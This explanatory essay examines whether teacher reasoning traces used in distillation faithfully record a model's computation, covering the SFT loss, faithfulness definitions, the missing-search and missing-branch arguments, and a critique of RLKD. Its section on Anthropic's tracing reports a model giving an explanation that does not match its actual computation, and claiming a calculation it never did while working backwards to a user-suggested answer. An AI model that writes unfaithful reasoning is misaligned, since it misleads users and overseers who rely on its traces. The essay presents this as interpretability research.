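# Teacher-generated reasoning traces: surface text or record of how the answer was reached

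## What is a teacher trace, and what would make it authentic?

A teacher trace is the step-by-step text that a large language model, the teacher, writes before or alongside its answer, and that developers collect to train another, usually smaller model, the student. Researchers call this procedure reasoning distillation because it aims to transfer the teacher's ability to reason. They disagree about whether the text can carry that ability. Some treat a trace as a record of how the teacher reached its answer, while others see it as text written in the style of reasoning that may have little to do with what happened inside the model.

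Language models process text as tokens, the units that software splits it into. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. At each step, the model takes in the question and everything written so far, gives every possible next token a probability, and adds one token to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text.

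A chain of thought is text of this kind that sets out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put a few worked examples into the prompt, and large models then wrote out steps of their own. Reasoning models no longer need the examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now train these models to produce explicit steps and let them run for longer on each problem, which uses more computing power when the model is run. Users may never see these steps. OpenAI, for example, bills customers for "reasoning tokens" that do not appear as answer text.

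In theory, writing out steps should help a model because one pass through the network does a fixed amount of sequential work, however hard the question. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* how written steps lift that limit. The model can write down a partial result and use it in the next pass, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. The text can therefore be part of the computation, but it need not be, since on an easy problem the network may reach the answer within a pass or two and write the steps anyway.

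Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in the same sentence that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. The first half of that sentence has been repeated more often than the second. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the phrase "reasoning traces" because it implies that the tokens resemble human steps and reveal the model's thinking. They prefer "intermediate tokens". "Trace" is still the usual word, but its use doesn't establish what, if anything, the text is a trace of.

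### What the training rewards

Each training example has three parts: a question, the teacher's trace and the teacher's answer. The usual way to train on them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the student so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. It does so by lowering this quantity, the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token of the trace and the answer, and p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the same quantity as minus the logarithm of the probability of the trace and answer together, given the question. The two forms are equal because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and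 the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Suppose the teacher's next token is "340". It adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if the student gave it 0.05. The upward push on the token's score is one minus the probability, so 0.1 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from an AI company that offers a training service, says the student moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to produce that token itself.

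So the loss rewards the student for predicting the teacher's text word by word. It has no term for truth, so a wrong product in that text affects the student's training as much as a right one of the same probability. It doesn't weight words by importance either, and "so" counts as much as "340". A student inclined to take another correct route, such as 17 × 25 − 17 where the teacher split 24 into 20 and 4, is trained toward the teacher's route instead. The loss also doesn't measure the teacher's internal computation. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities perfectly would write what the teacher writes and reach the lowest possible loss, however either network produced its text.

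In practice the student receives less than those probabilities. In an older form of distillation, which Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute to work by Hinton and others in 2015, the student matched the teacher's whole distribution over answers, including answers nearly as likely as the top one. Training on traces mostly uses sampled text instead, because makers of proprietary models often don't release the probabilities, and because different families of models split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities would not correspond. As Thinking Machines points out, sampling leads to the same objective on average, but any one trace records a single path and omits the others the teacher might as easily have taken.

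The loss also doesn't account for the student's own mistakes. During training the student always continues from the teacher's words, but in use it continues from its own, and an early mistake can lead it into situations the teacher's text never covered. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning (RL) does train the student on its own outputs, by rewarding some over others, but it gives less detailed feedback. If the student works through 17 × 24 and gets 398, the reward shows that the attempt failed but not which step was wrong.

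A loss like that raises the question of what the student learns. Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, ask whether distillation passes on the "cognitive" properties of large models or is "merely replicating the superficial appearance of their reasoning". One reason for doubt, they say, is that the traces may not capture the teacher's underlying process. Whether the teacher's text is true to what it did is a separate question from whether such text teaches the student anything beyond a manner of writing. Answering one need not settle the other, so it helps to have separate terms for the things a trace can get right.

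### Five properties and one multiplication

A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that 340 + 68 = 408. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. This trace is valid, and because it is arithmetic, anyone can check it with a calculator without knowing anything about the model.

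A faithful trace reports the process that produced the answer. If the network formed the two partial products and added them, the text is faithful. But if it had seen "17 × 24 = 408" often enough to recall it whole, and the partial products played no part in producing the answer, the same text is unfaithful, even though every line is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes a related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns against conflating them. A valid trace is about as plausible as a trace can be, which makes the recalled case hard to spot.

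A complete trace includes everything that influenced the answer. No trace could meet this standard literally, because a network does far more arithmetic than anyone could write down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask only for the critical causes, not every internal computation. For example, a note in the prompt reading "the answer is 408" would be a critical cause if the model relied on it.

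Changing the text and the hidden process separately gives these cases:

| What the model wrote | What produced the answer | Valid? | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | The two products and their sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same text | Recall of 408 | Yes | No | No |
| The same text | The two products, plus a note in the prompt giving 408 | Yes | As far as it goes | No |
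| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 78; so 408 | Something other than the written steps | No | No | No |
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 78; 340 + 78 = 418 | Exactly those steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I remember that 17 × 24 = 408" | Recall of 408 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row has a right answer and a wrong trace. Following the written steps gives 418, so something not in the trace must have produced the 408. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. A developer who checks only final answers when collecting traces would keep this trace. The fifth row has a wrong answer and a trace that accurately records the mistake behind it. Nwadike and colleagues make the general point that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

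Barez and colleagues define the terms differently, using faithfulness to cover completeness, soundness (roughly, validity) and two causal conditions: the steps must matter to the conclusion, and the conclusion must depend on the steps. They are inconsistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. The fifth row shows why soundness is better kept separate from faithfulness.

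Completeness also has competing definitions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a trace C as complete if, once C is known, the prompt P adds little information about the answer A. Formally, the conditional mutual information I(A; P | C) is close to zero. This definition is easier to work with than one based on critical causes, but it is weaker. The recalled trace in the second row meets it because the trace contains "408", so the prompt adds nothing about the answer. The paper therefore requires two further properties for a trace to count as faithful.

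Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, assess traces from the reader's side, with separate scores for coverage and legibility. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output, and the recalled trace passes that test too. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, which is the fourth property, readability. A muddled trace that wanders down wrong paths can be perfectly legible, while one in a language the user doesn't know scores badly on legibility but may still have full coverage. They say that neither score measures faithfulness, which they think nobody can measure directly because nobody can yet read a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning.

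The last property, usefulness for training, depends on both the trace and the student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) judges a trace by whether it improves a given student more than the answers alone would, and separates the choice of traces from the way training uses them. The trace in the last row of the table would probably do poorly on that measure. It is valid, faithful, complete and readable, but a student could learn one product from it without learning anything about multiplication.

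The first two rows matter more because their text is identical. The SFT loss depends only on the tokens, so the faithful and unfaithful traces change the student in exactly the same way. Faithfulness therefore can't affect how useful a given piece of text is. It could still matter across a large collection, if teachers that work through their steps generally write different text from teachers that add reasoning to a remembered answer. Whether they do is an empirical question, and some researchers have gone ahead without an answer. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer and generates new reasoning for it in the style of the student's model family. Its stated aim is a useful trace "rather than a verbatim reconstruction of the teacher's hidden reasoning".

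If an authentic trace is a true record of how the teacher reached its answer, then of the five properties it needs faithfulness and, at least for the causes that mattered, completeness. Validity and readability are useful but don't show that a trace is authentic. The RLKD paper, the source of the phrase "authentic reasoning" in this debate, sets a stricter standard because it counts the choices the teacher did not take as part of the reasoning.

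### Who needs to know

People who train students care first about whether traces are useful. If false traces teach as well as true ones, insisting on true ones is wasted effort. But missing steps could harm learning even if false ones do not. A teacher that can compute 17 × 24 without writing out the partial products may omit them from the trace, and a student that cannot do the sum in one step is then trained to do something it can't. The question also matters commercially. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that traces reflect how frontier models reason their way to an output, and that this makes them a prime target for outsiders who want to copy a model's abilities. Copying would be a concern even if traces were merely good training material, and the brief gives no argument for its further claim that they show how the model reasons.

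People who read traces to understand a model need those traces to be faithful. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimate that 21.7% of them base a central claim on treating the trace as an account of the model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so the figures are rough, but they suggest the assumption is common. Catching misbehaviour requires less. Emmons and colleagues argue that a monitor needs the incriminating reasoning to appear in the text in a form it can read.

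What a student model learns from the traces also matters to the people who use distilled models, often without knowing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, small models can run on the user's own device, answer faster and cost less. A student that has learned to work through a multiplication should cope with numbers it has never seen, while one that has learned only how such workings look may set out two partial products and get them wrong. The two could score the same on familiar problems, which is why Matos and colleagues call task accuracy an inadequate and potentially misleading measure of what distillation has passed on.

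## Why say that a written reasoning path shows only the surface?

Researchers mean different things when they say that a trace shows only the surface of a teacher's reasoning. Some mean that the network reached its answer by a different computation from the one in the text. Others mean that the text leaves out the search that led to the solution. Xu, Pang and colleagues, in *RLKD*, mean that it leaves out the options the teacher could have taken at each step but didn't. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. A different computation would make the trace false, while missing search or options would only make it incomplete.

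### A different computation

A model could recall that 17 × 24 = 408 and then write out partial products it never used. That example is imagined, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case that comes close. Researchers there studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a recognisable concept such as "a number ending in 6", and traced which features activated which others.

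When the researchers asked for the sum in one word, the model output 95. The network used two parallel paths to compute it. In the path for rough size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for a sum ending in 5. The paths then combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

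The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the standard school method, and every step is correct. But only the part about the last digit resembles the paths the researchers found, and nothing in those paths corresponds to carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests a reason. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide. As a general argument, this runs:

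1. A network learns how to compute answers and how to write explanations from different signals.
2. Nothing in the training makes the two agree.
3. In at least one case that researchers have traced, they disagree.
4. So nobody can assume that a written account reports the computation.

This conclusion limits what a reader may assume about a trace, but it doesn't imply that most traces are false. The addition case is weaker evidence about teacher traces than it looks. The model gave its explanation after answering, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer, whereas a teacher usually writes its trace before the answer.

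Anthropic also looked at reasoning that came before the answer, and found that the same model wrote a faithful step on an easy problem and unfaithful ones on a hard problem. On the easy problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the model's internal features matched its written step of taking the square root of 64. The hard problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily work out. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8.

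Anthropic reports that even on short prompts its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The tracing could have missed a carrying step, although the two paths it found are enough to give 95. Other models also appear to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that works on circular representations of numbers. People don't explain sums in this way, so a model that imitates their explanations won't describe these methods.

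How much this matters depends on the level of detail. Suppose a teacher writes 340 + 68 = 408, and its network does add those two numbers, by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. The line correctly reports which numbers the network added and the result, but not how it added them. The model's account of 36 + 59 was false because the researchers had asked how it carried out a single step. Teacher traces mostly report the results of steps, so the argument applies fully only where the network did not use the written steps at all, as with the cosine.

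### Whether to call the text reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues would go further and stop calling these tokens reasoning or thinking. They call the habit wishful and poorly supported, and argue that it gives users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in its reasoning model R1, which sometimes wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had just seen the answer. When a person says "aha", something has changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state to change, because the pass after "aha" differs from the pass before it only in having one more token as input.

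This isn't enough to support their conclusion. A network can do a lot of computation before it writes a word, even if it keeps no separate memory from one pass to the next. Anthropic had Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Something like a plan existed before the model wrote the second line. It is still unknown whether anything comparable comes before an "aha", and finding out requires measurements inside the network.

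Their point about confidence has better support. In an experiment by members of the group, people judged answers they could not check. Those who saw a trace, or a summary of one, were more likely to accept an answer even when it was wrong. The history of R1 also suggests that its traces sound human partly because of fine-tuning. DeepSeek first trained a version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company added fine-tuning on curated English traces. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made the answers less accurate, and nobody measured any gain in the validity of the traces.

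They also rely on experiments in which models learned to solve mazes about as well from traces for other mazes as from the correct ones. That result may not carry over to other tasks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school arithmetic problems, and the model trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind as the number of operations grew.

The position is also narrower than the phrase "stop anthropomorphizing" in its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls, which have to make sense to an outside program, summaries that a model writes afterwards, and research into how the tokens help the model itself. They also concede that the tokens can have a meaning people would recognise. They hold only that the tokens need not have one, and that where they do, the match may be a coincidence inherited from the training data.

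As an alternative they suggest treating the tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

PA, the extra text, doesn't have to make sense to a person, but it can. With 17 × 24, it might help precisely because it contains the partial products 340 and 68, in which case they serve as the intermediate steps they appear to be.

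*State over Tokens* (2025) probably gives the best reply. It grants that the tokens do not faithfully explain the computation, but adds that they are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as steps towards it. The tokens carry the state of the computation from one pass to the next, much as someone doing a long sum writes partial results in the margin. An onlooker might misread those figures, but the sum still depends on them. It is then fair to call the process "reasoning", even where the tokens describe it badly.

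Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the text by changing the text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two other models and, as its title indicates, the outputs changed. When this happens, refusing to call the tokens reasoning seems too strong. *State over Tokens* goes too far when it denies without qualification that the tokens faithfully explain the computation, since at least one written step in Anthropic's square-root example matched the network's activity.

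### The missing search

A proof can be correct in every line and still not show how anyone found it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem starts with a finite set of points, no three on the same line, and a line through one of them. The line turns clockwise about that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. Can one choose the starting point and line so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often?

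The answer is yes, and the proof takes a few sentences. It begins by choosing a line with about half of the points on each side, a choice that makes sense only to someone who already knows how the proof ends. It then shows that the turning line must eventually pass through each of the other points. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found this proof, and they did so by experimenting with the geometry. Most contestants tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the outline around the outermost points), without success.

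Xiang and colleagues write the process as a chain:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

Here q is the question, the z's are the thoughts that led to the solution, the s's are the written steps and a is the answer. Textbooks print the s's and leave out the z's. The argument is then:

1. People solve hard problems by exploring, and they abandon much of what they try.
2. Written solutions leave the exploration out.
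3. A model that trains on written solutions learns to produce text like them.
4. So it learns what solutions look like without learning how to find them.

A model that goes straight from q to s₁ has to work through all the z's inside the network, which it may not be able to do for a hard problem. Xiang and colleagues want models to write the z's out, and call the result a meta chain of thought. They don't apply the argument to easy problems. A textbook solution to a school algebra or long multiplication problem shows how to get the answer, because anyone who follows the steps will reach it.

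Some of the evidence comes from how much models write. On a set of competition problems, ordinary language models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote about as much as people did on the easiest problems and far more on the hard ones, where its lead over most other models was also larger. Xiang and colleagues infer that the ordinary models were matching the solutions in their training data, and hypothesise that o1's longer text is closer to the real process of finding a solution.

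They also describe an experiment in which Ye and others put wrong steps into training solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. A model trained with wrong steps inserted at a rate of 50% solved 94% of hard problems, compared with 78% for one trained on clean solutions. The model had only 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, but its direction matches the argument's prediction.

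The missing-search argument is hard to use against the traces that developers now collect from reasoning models, because those traces are full of false starts. Xiang and colleagues themselves examined traces from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on a single mathematics problem. They found places where each model returned to an earlier point, and in R1 and Gemini they also found checks before the final answer. The premise that the text leaves out the exploration is plainly true of a textbook proof but at best partly true of these traces.

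The claim may still be partly true, because the false starts on the page may not be the ones that mattered. Xiang and colleagues think a network can do some of the search without writing it down. They hypothesize that o1's developers trained it on examples of search, but they don't claim that it runs a search procedure when people use it. A model can pick up "wait, let me go back" from such examples as a turn of phrase.

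Visible backtracking is not a reliable sign of good search either. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) labels parts of a trace by function and gives two examples. The correct trace, 3,174 tokens long, mixes changes of strategy with checks throughout. The incorrect one is mostly backtracking and counterarguments, with noticeably fewer checks. These labels describe the wording, so they can't show whether the network actually pursued the line of reasoning that the text abandons.

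Even a trace built to record a search leaves most of it out. Xiang and colleagues built such traces with Gemini 1.5 and a search program. To score each partial solution, they had the model complete it 128 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. A single search took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The trace lists the steps and their scores but not the thousands of completions used to calculate those scores. For a long trace, it is therefore more useful to ask how much of the search is missing, and whether the missing part affected the answer, than whether anything is missing.

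### The missing branches

Xu and colleagues object that a trace could include every false start and still leave out the options that the teacher never tried. They divide each step of reasoning into meta-reasoning, which picks a sub-problem from several candidates, and solving, which answers it.

One of their examples concerns a cubic polynomial x³ + ax² + bx + c with three real roots, two of which differ by λ. The task is to find the largest possible value of (2a³ + 27c − 9ab)/λ³, given that the third root is greater than the average of the other two. The trace starts by writing a, b and c in terms of the roots, which leads to a simpler function of one variable and to the answer, 3√3/2. Another solver might notice that the top of the fraction is 27 times the polynomial's value at x = −a/3, and start there. Both routes work, and a trace that takes one doesn't mention the other. From this Xu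 and colleagues argue:

1. At each step the teacher selects one sub-problem from several.
2. Authentic reasoning includes that selection, and so includes the candidates the teacher passed over.
3. A trace records only the sub-problem the teacher selected.
4. So a trace shows only part of the teacher's authentic reasoning.
5. SFT trains the student on that one path, token by token.
6. So the student memorises the path and does not learn how to select.

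They credit this picture to human cognitive neuroscience, but the two works they cite for it come from AI. One is Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The other is an earlier version of a paper by Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, which calls thinking about one's own thinking an old idea in AI and offers a framework for research on it. The basic problem in this tradition is how an agent with limited time should decide whether to act on its plan or keep trying to improve it.

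*Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the rule Russell and Wefald proposed for choosing computations. A computation's value is how much the agent can expect it to improve the decision, assuming the agent continues in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for the computing. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops computing when none has a value above zero. For example, it should plan for another minute if that would save three minutes of travel, but set off if it would save only half a minute.

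Xu and colleagues keep the idea of selecting what to compute but leave out the resources that computation uses. Borrowing part of a theory is fine, but rational metareasoning supports their first premise less than the mention of neuroscience suggests, because it describes how an agent ought to choose what to compute. It provides no evidence that brains or language models choose that way.

Cox and Raja describe Meta-AQUA, an older program for understanding stories, which stored its decisions in a data structure so that another part of the program could determine why an explanation had failed. The programmers built that trace as a log, whereas a language model generates its reasoning trace the same way it generates the rest of its output.

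### Does the loss remove the branches?

Xu and colleagues write that SFT "collapses this rich structure into a flat sequence of token prediction". We can check whether the loss does this with a small calculation.

Suppose that at some point in a problem the teacher takes sub-problem A in 70% of its attempts and B in 30%, and that a developer collects a very large number of attempts. The student gives A the probability q and B the probability 1 − q. Its average loss at this fork is

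L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.3q = 0.7(1 − q), that is, when q = 0.7. The loss is higher on either side:

| Student's probability of taking A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | infinite |

So the student with the lowest loss splits 70/30, as the teacher does, and a student that always takes A has infinite loss. The same holds at every fork, because the loss adds up over the whole text. Xiang and colleagues describe this kind of training more generally as making a model approximate the distribution of its data.

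The loss also rewards a student for learning when to take each branch. Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally common types of question, and the teacher takes A 95% of the time on one type and 45% on the other. A student that splits 70/30 on every question has a loss of 0.611, while one that matches the teacher on each type has a loss of 0.443. This is the selection that Xu and colleagues say SFT can't teach, at least to the extent that the teacher's choices show in its text.

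Students may well lose the branches in practice, but for other reasons. One is that developers collect few traces per question. With a single trace, there is a 70% chance that B never appears, in which case the student does best on that question alone by always taking A. The chance falls to 24% with four traces and about 6% with eight. Coverage is worse for long problems. Ten forks of this kind give 1,024 possible paths, and even the most likely one comes up less than 3% of the time, so no practical number of traces would cover them all.

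The student therefore has to generalise from one question to another. Given 1,000 similar questions with one trace each, about 700 traces will take A and 300 will take B. If the student treats the questions as alike, it will learn the 70/30 split. If it memorises which question went with which branch, its training loss will be lower, but it will have learned nothing it can use on a new question.

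Choices outside the loss can also make the split more uneven. If A leads to a right answer 90% of the time and B 50%, and the developer keeps only traces with right answers, the 70/30 split becomes about 81/19. If whoever runs the student always takes its most probable next token, the student will choose A every time, even if it learned the 70/30 split perfectly.

These causes would fit the finding by Xu and colleagues that, over 16 attempts at each question, DeepSeek-R1 varied its steps more than a student trained on its traces did. The measurement also shows that anyone who can sample the teacher repeatedly will see the branches.

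Whether a trace should mention B depends on how the teacher arrived at A. If the network compared the two and the comparison determined which one it took, the comparison helped cause the answer, and a complete trace would include it. But the software that runs a language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw. If A came up in the draw, there was no comparison to report, and the 30% describes what the teacher would have done on other occasions. In both cases, a trace that records A is a faithful account of the path taken, as long as the teacher reached its answer through A.

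## Does training on reasoning structure recover something that imitation loses?

If SFT loses the branches in a teacher's reasoning, a method that trains on those branches should produce a better student. Xu and colleagues built RLKD to do this. An RLKD student writes its own attempts at a problem, and software scores each attempt partly by how closely its steps follow those in a DeepSeek-R1 trace. The student never trains on the teacher's text directly. These students beat several comparison models, and Xu and colleagues infer that RLKD passes on R1's "authentic reasoning", while SFT students tend to memorise its paths. Whether that follows depends on what the reward measures and which models they compared.

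### From running text to steps

An R1 trace is long running text with no marked steps. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rewrite traces from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles with R1's reasoning attached. Each rewritten step has three parts:

- the meta-reasoning, a plan for what to work on next
- a sub-question
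- the answer to the sub-question

The trace for the cubic polynomial problem becomes six steps. The first sub-question is how to write a, b and c in terms of the roots, and its answer is the three formulas. The last two steps check a constraint and restate the result.

DeepSeek-V3 checked each rewrite against the instructions, and GPT-4o tried again when one failed. Xu and colleagues dropped a trace after three failed retries, which left 93,625 pairs of trace and step list. They used these pairs to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to do the same conversion. It made one pass over the data to learn the plans, one to learn the questions and answers, and one to learn everything together.

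GPT-4o had to supply a plan for every step, whether or not R1 had written one. In the cubic example, the first plan includes a reason for choosing the form, which is that it simplifies the problem through symmetry. Xu and colleagues print the rewritten steps but not the original trace, so readers can't tell whether R1 gave that reason or GPT-4o added it.

### How the reward works

During training, the converter turns both the teacher's trace and the student's attempt into step lists. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then compares the lists step by step from the start. A step earns 1 point if the plans match, halved if the sub-questions differ and halved again if the answers differ. The comparison ends at the first step where the plans don't match.

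Suppose the teacher's trace has four steps:

| Step | Plan | Sub-question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | 1 |
| 2 | Same | Same | Different | 0.5 |
| 3 | Different | Not compared | Not compared | 0 |
| 4 | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | 0 |

The student scores 1.5 out of a possible 4. It gets nothing for the fourth step, even if that step matches the teacher's exactly. Xu and colleagues stop scoring early because later steps depend on earlier ones, and because they want to keep the student from earning points without really following the teacher.

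The total reward combines the structure score with a reward for a correct final answer and two rewards for using the required format, weighted 3:3:2:2.

The combined reward goes into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO has the student attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts with one another. This saves the cost of a separate model that estimates how good an attempt is. Each attempt gets an advantage:

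advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. RLKD also uses groups of four.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. So although RLKD compares the lists step by step, the student learns only from the total score, which doesn't show where an attempt diverged from the teacher's reasoning.

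Adding the structure score can reverse the effect of the outcome reward. Here are four imagined attempts at the same four-step problem, all in the correct format:

| Attempt | Final answer | Structure score | Advantage from outcome alone | Advantage from outcome and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the teacher throughout | Right | 4 | +1 | +1.66 |
| Takes another valid route from the start | Right | 0 | +1 | −0.46 |
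| Starts like the teacher, then goes wrong | Wrong | 1.5 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Takes another route and goes wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |

The last column assumes that the structure score is added to the total without rescaling. The published algorithm does none, and the training plot from Xu and colleagues has scores above 1. If so, training makes the second attempt less likely even though it is correct, and ranks it below a wrong attempt that began the way the teacher did. Stopping at the first different plan therefore penalises the kind of alternative branch that RLKD is meant to preserve.

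The same plot shows average structure scores on an axis marked from 0.5 to 1.5. Scores that low suggest that the comparison usually ends within the first few steps, so much of a longer trace would not affect the reward.

### What the reward can carry

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score compares two linear sequences, but argue that it captures branches once RL is added, because the student samples different sub-problems and the reward guides it towards the right ones. We can check this with the earlier example. The teacher takes sub-problem A in 70% of its attempts and B in 30%, and the SFT loss is lowest when the student copies that split.

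Suppose the student takes A with probability q, and the reward compares it with one teacher trace per question. The plans match when both take A or both take B, so the expected score for this step is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The average reward rises steadily with q. A student that copies the 70/30 split earns 0.58 on average, while one that always takes A earns 0.70. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of the update but not its direction. At a fork like this, then, a student earns more structure reward by dropping the less common branch, which is the fault Xu and colleagues find in SFT.

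A short training run may stop well before that point, and the outcome reward favors B if B works better. The structure reward can also teach the student which branch the teacher prefers for each type of question. This is a real form of selection, but the SFT loss also rewards it, and SFT keeps the minority branch.

A more basic difficulty is that RLKD computes its reward from the written traces. If R1 considered two sub-problems but mentioned only one, neither the converter nor the matcher can recover the other. GPT-4o may add a plausible plan, but that plan would come from GPT-4o rather than R1. So whatever RLKD passes on from R1 was already in R1's text. If the method works, it is evidence that traces contain more useful information than SFT extracts, which is almost the opposite of the claim that they show only the surface.

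RL can also reinforce only what the student writes. If none of the student's attempts includes a useful sub-problem, GRPO cannot reinforce one, whereas an SFT trace can show the student a step it would never have tried.

Training could recover the branches a trace leaves out by using the teacher's next-token probabilities, which show a 70/30 split between two continuations even when the trace contains only one. *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that combines these probabilities with RL and outperformed GRPO. The method works best with teachers whose weights are public, such as R1.

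### The results and their baselines

Xu and colleagues applied RLKD to two students, using 3,200 training questions for each. One was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pre-trained on extra mathematics. The other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already gone through SFT on 800,000 examples from R1.

They tested the students on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single answer, and pass@64 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. All scores are percentages:

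| Model | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@64 | GPQA pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 14.6 | 50.0 | 30.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLKD | 21.0 | 70.0 | 32.7 | 73.9 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 52.4 | 83.3 | 50.2 | 93.2 |
| R1-distilled 7B with PPO | 52.9 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 94.0 |
| R1-distilled 7B with GRPO | 52.3 | 83.3 | 49.8 | 93.7 |
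| R1-distilled 7B with RLKD | 53.6 | 86.7 | 52.8 | 95.1 |

PPO is an older RL method. The Instruct model is the same base model after Alibaba trained it with SFT on about 2.9 million examples and RL on 66,000.

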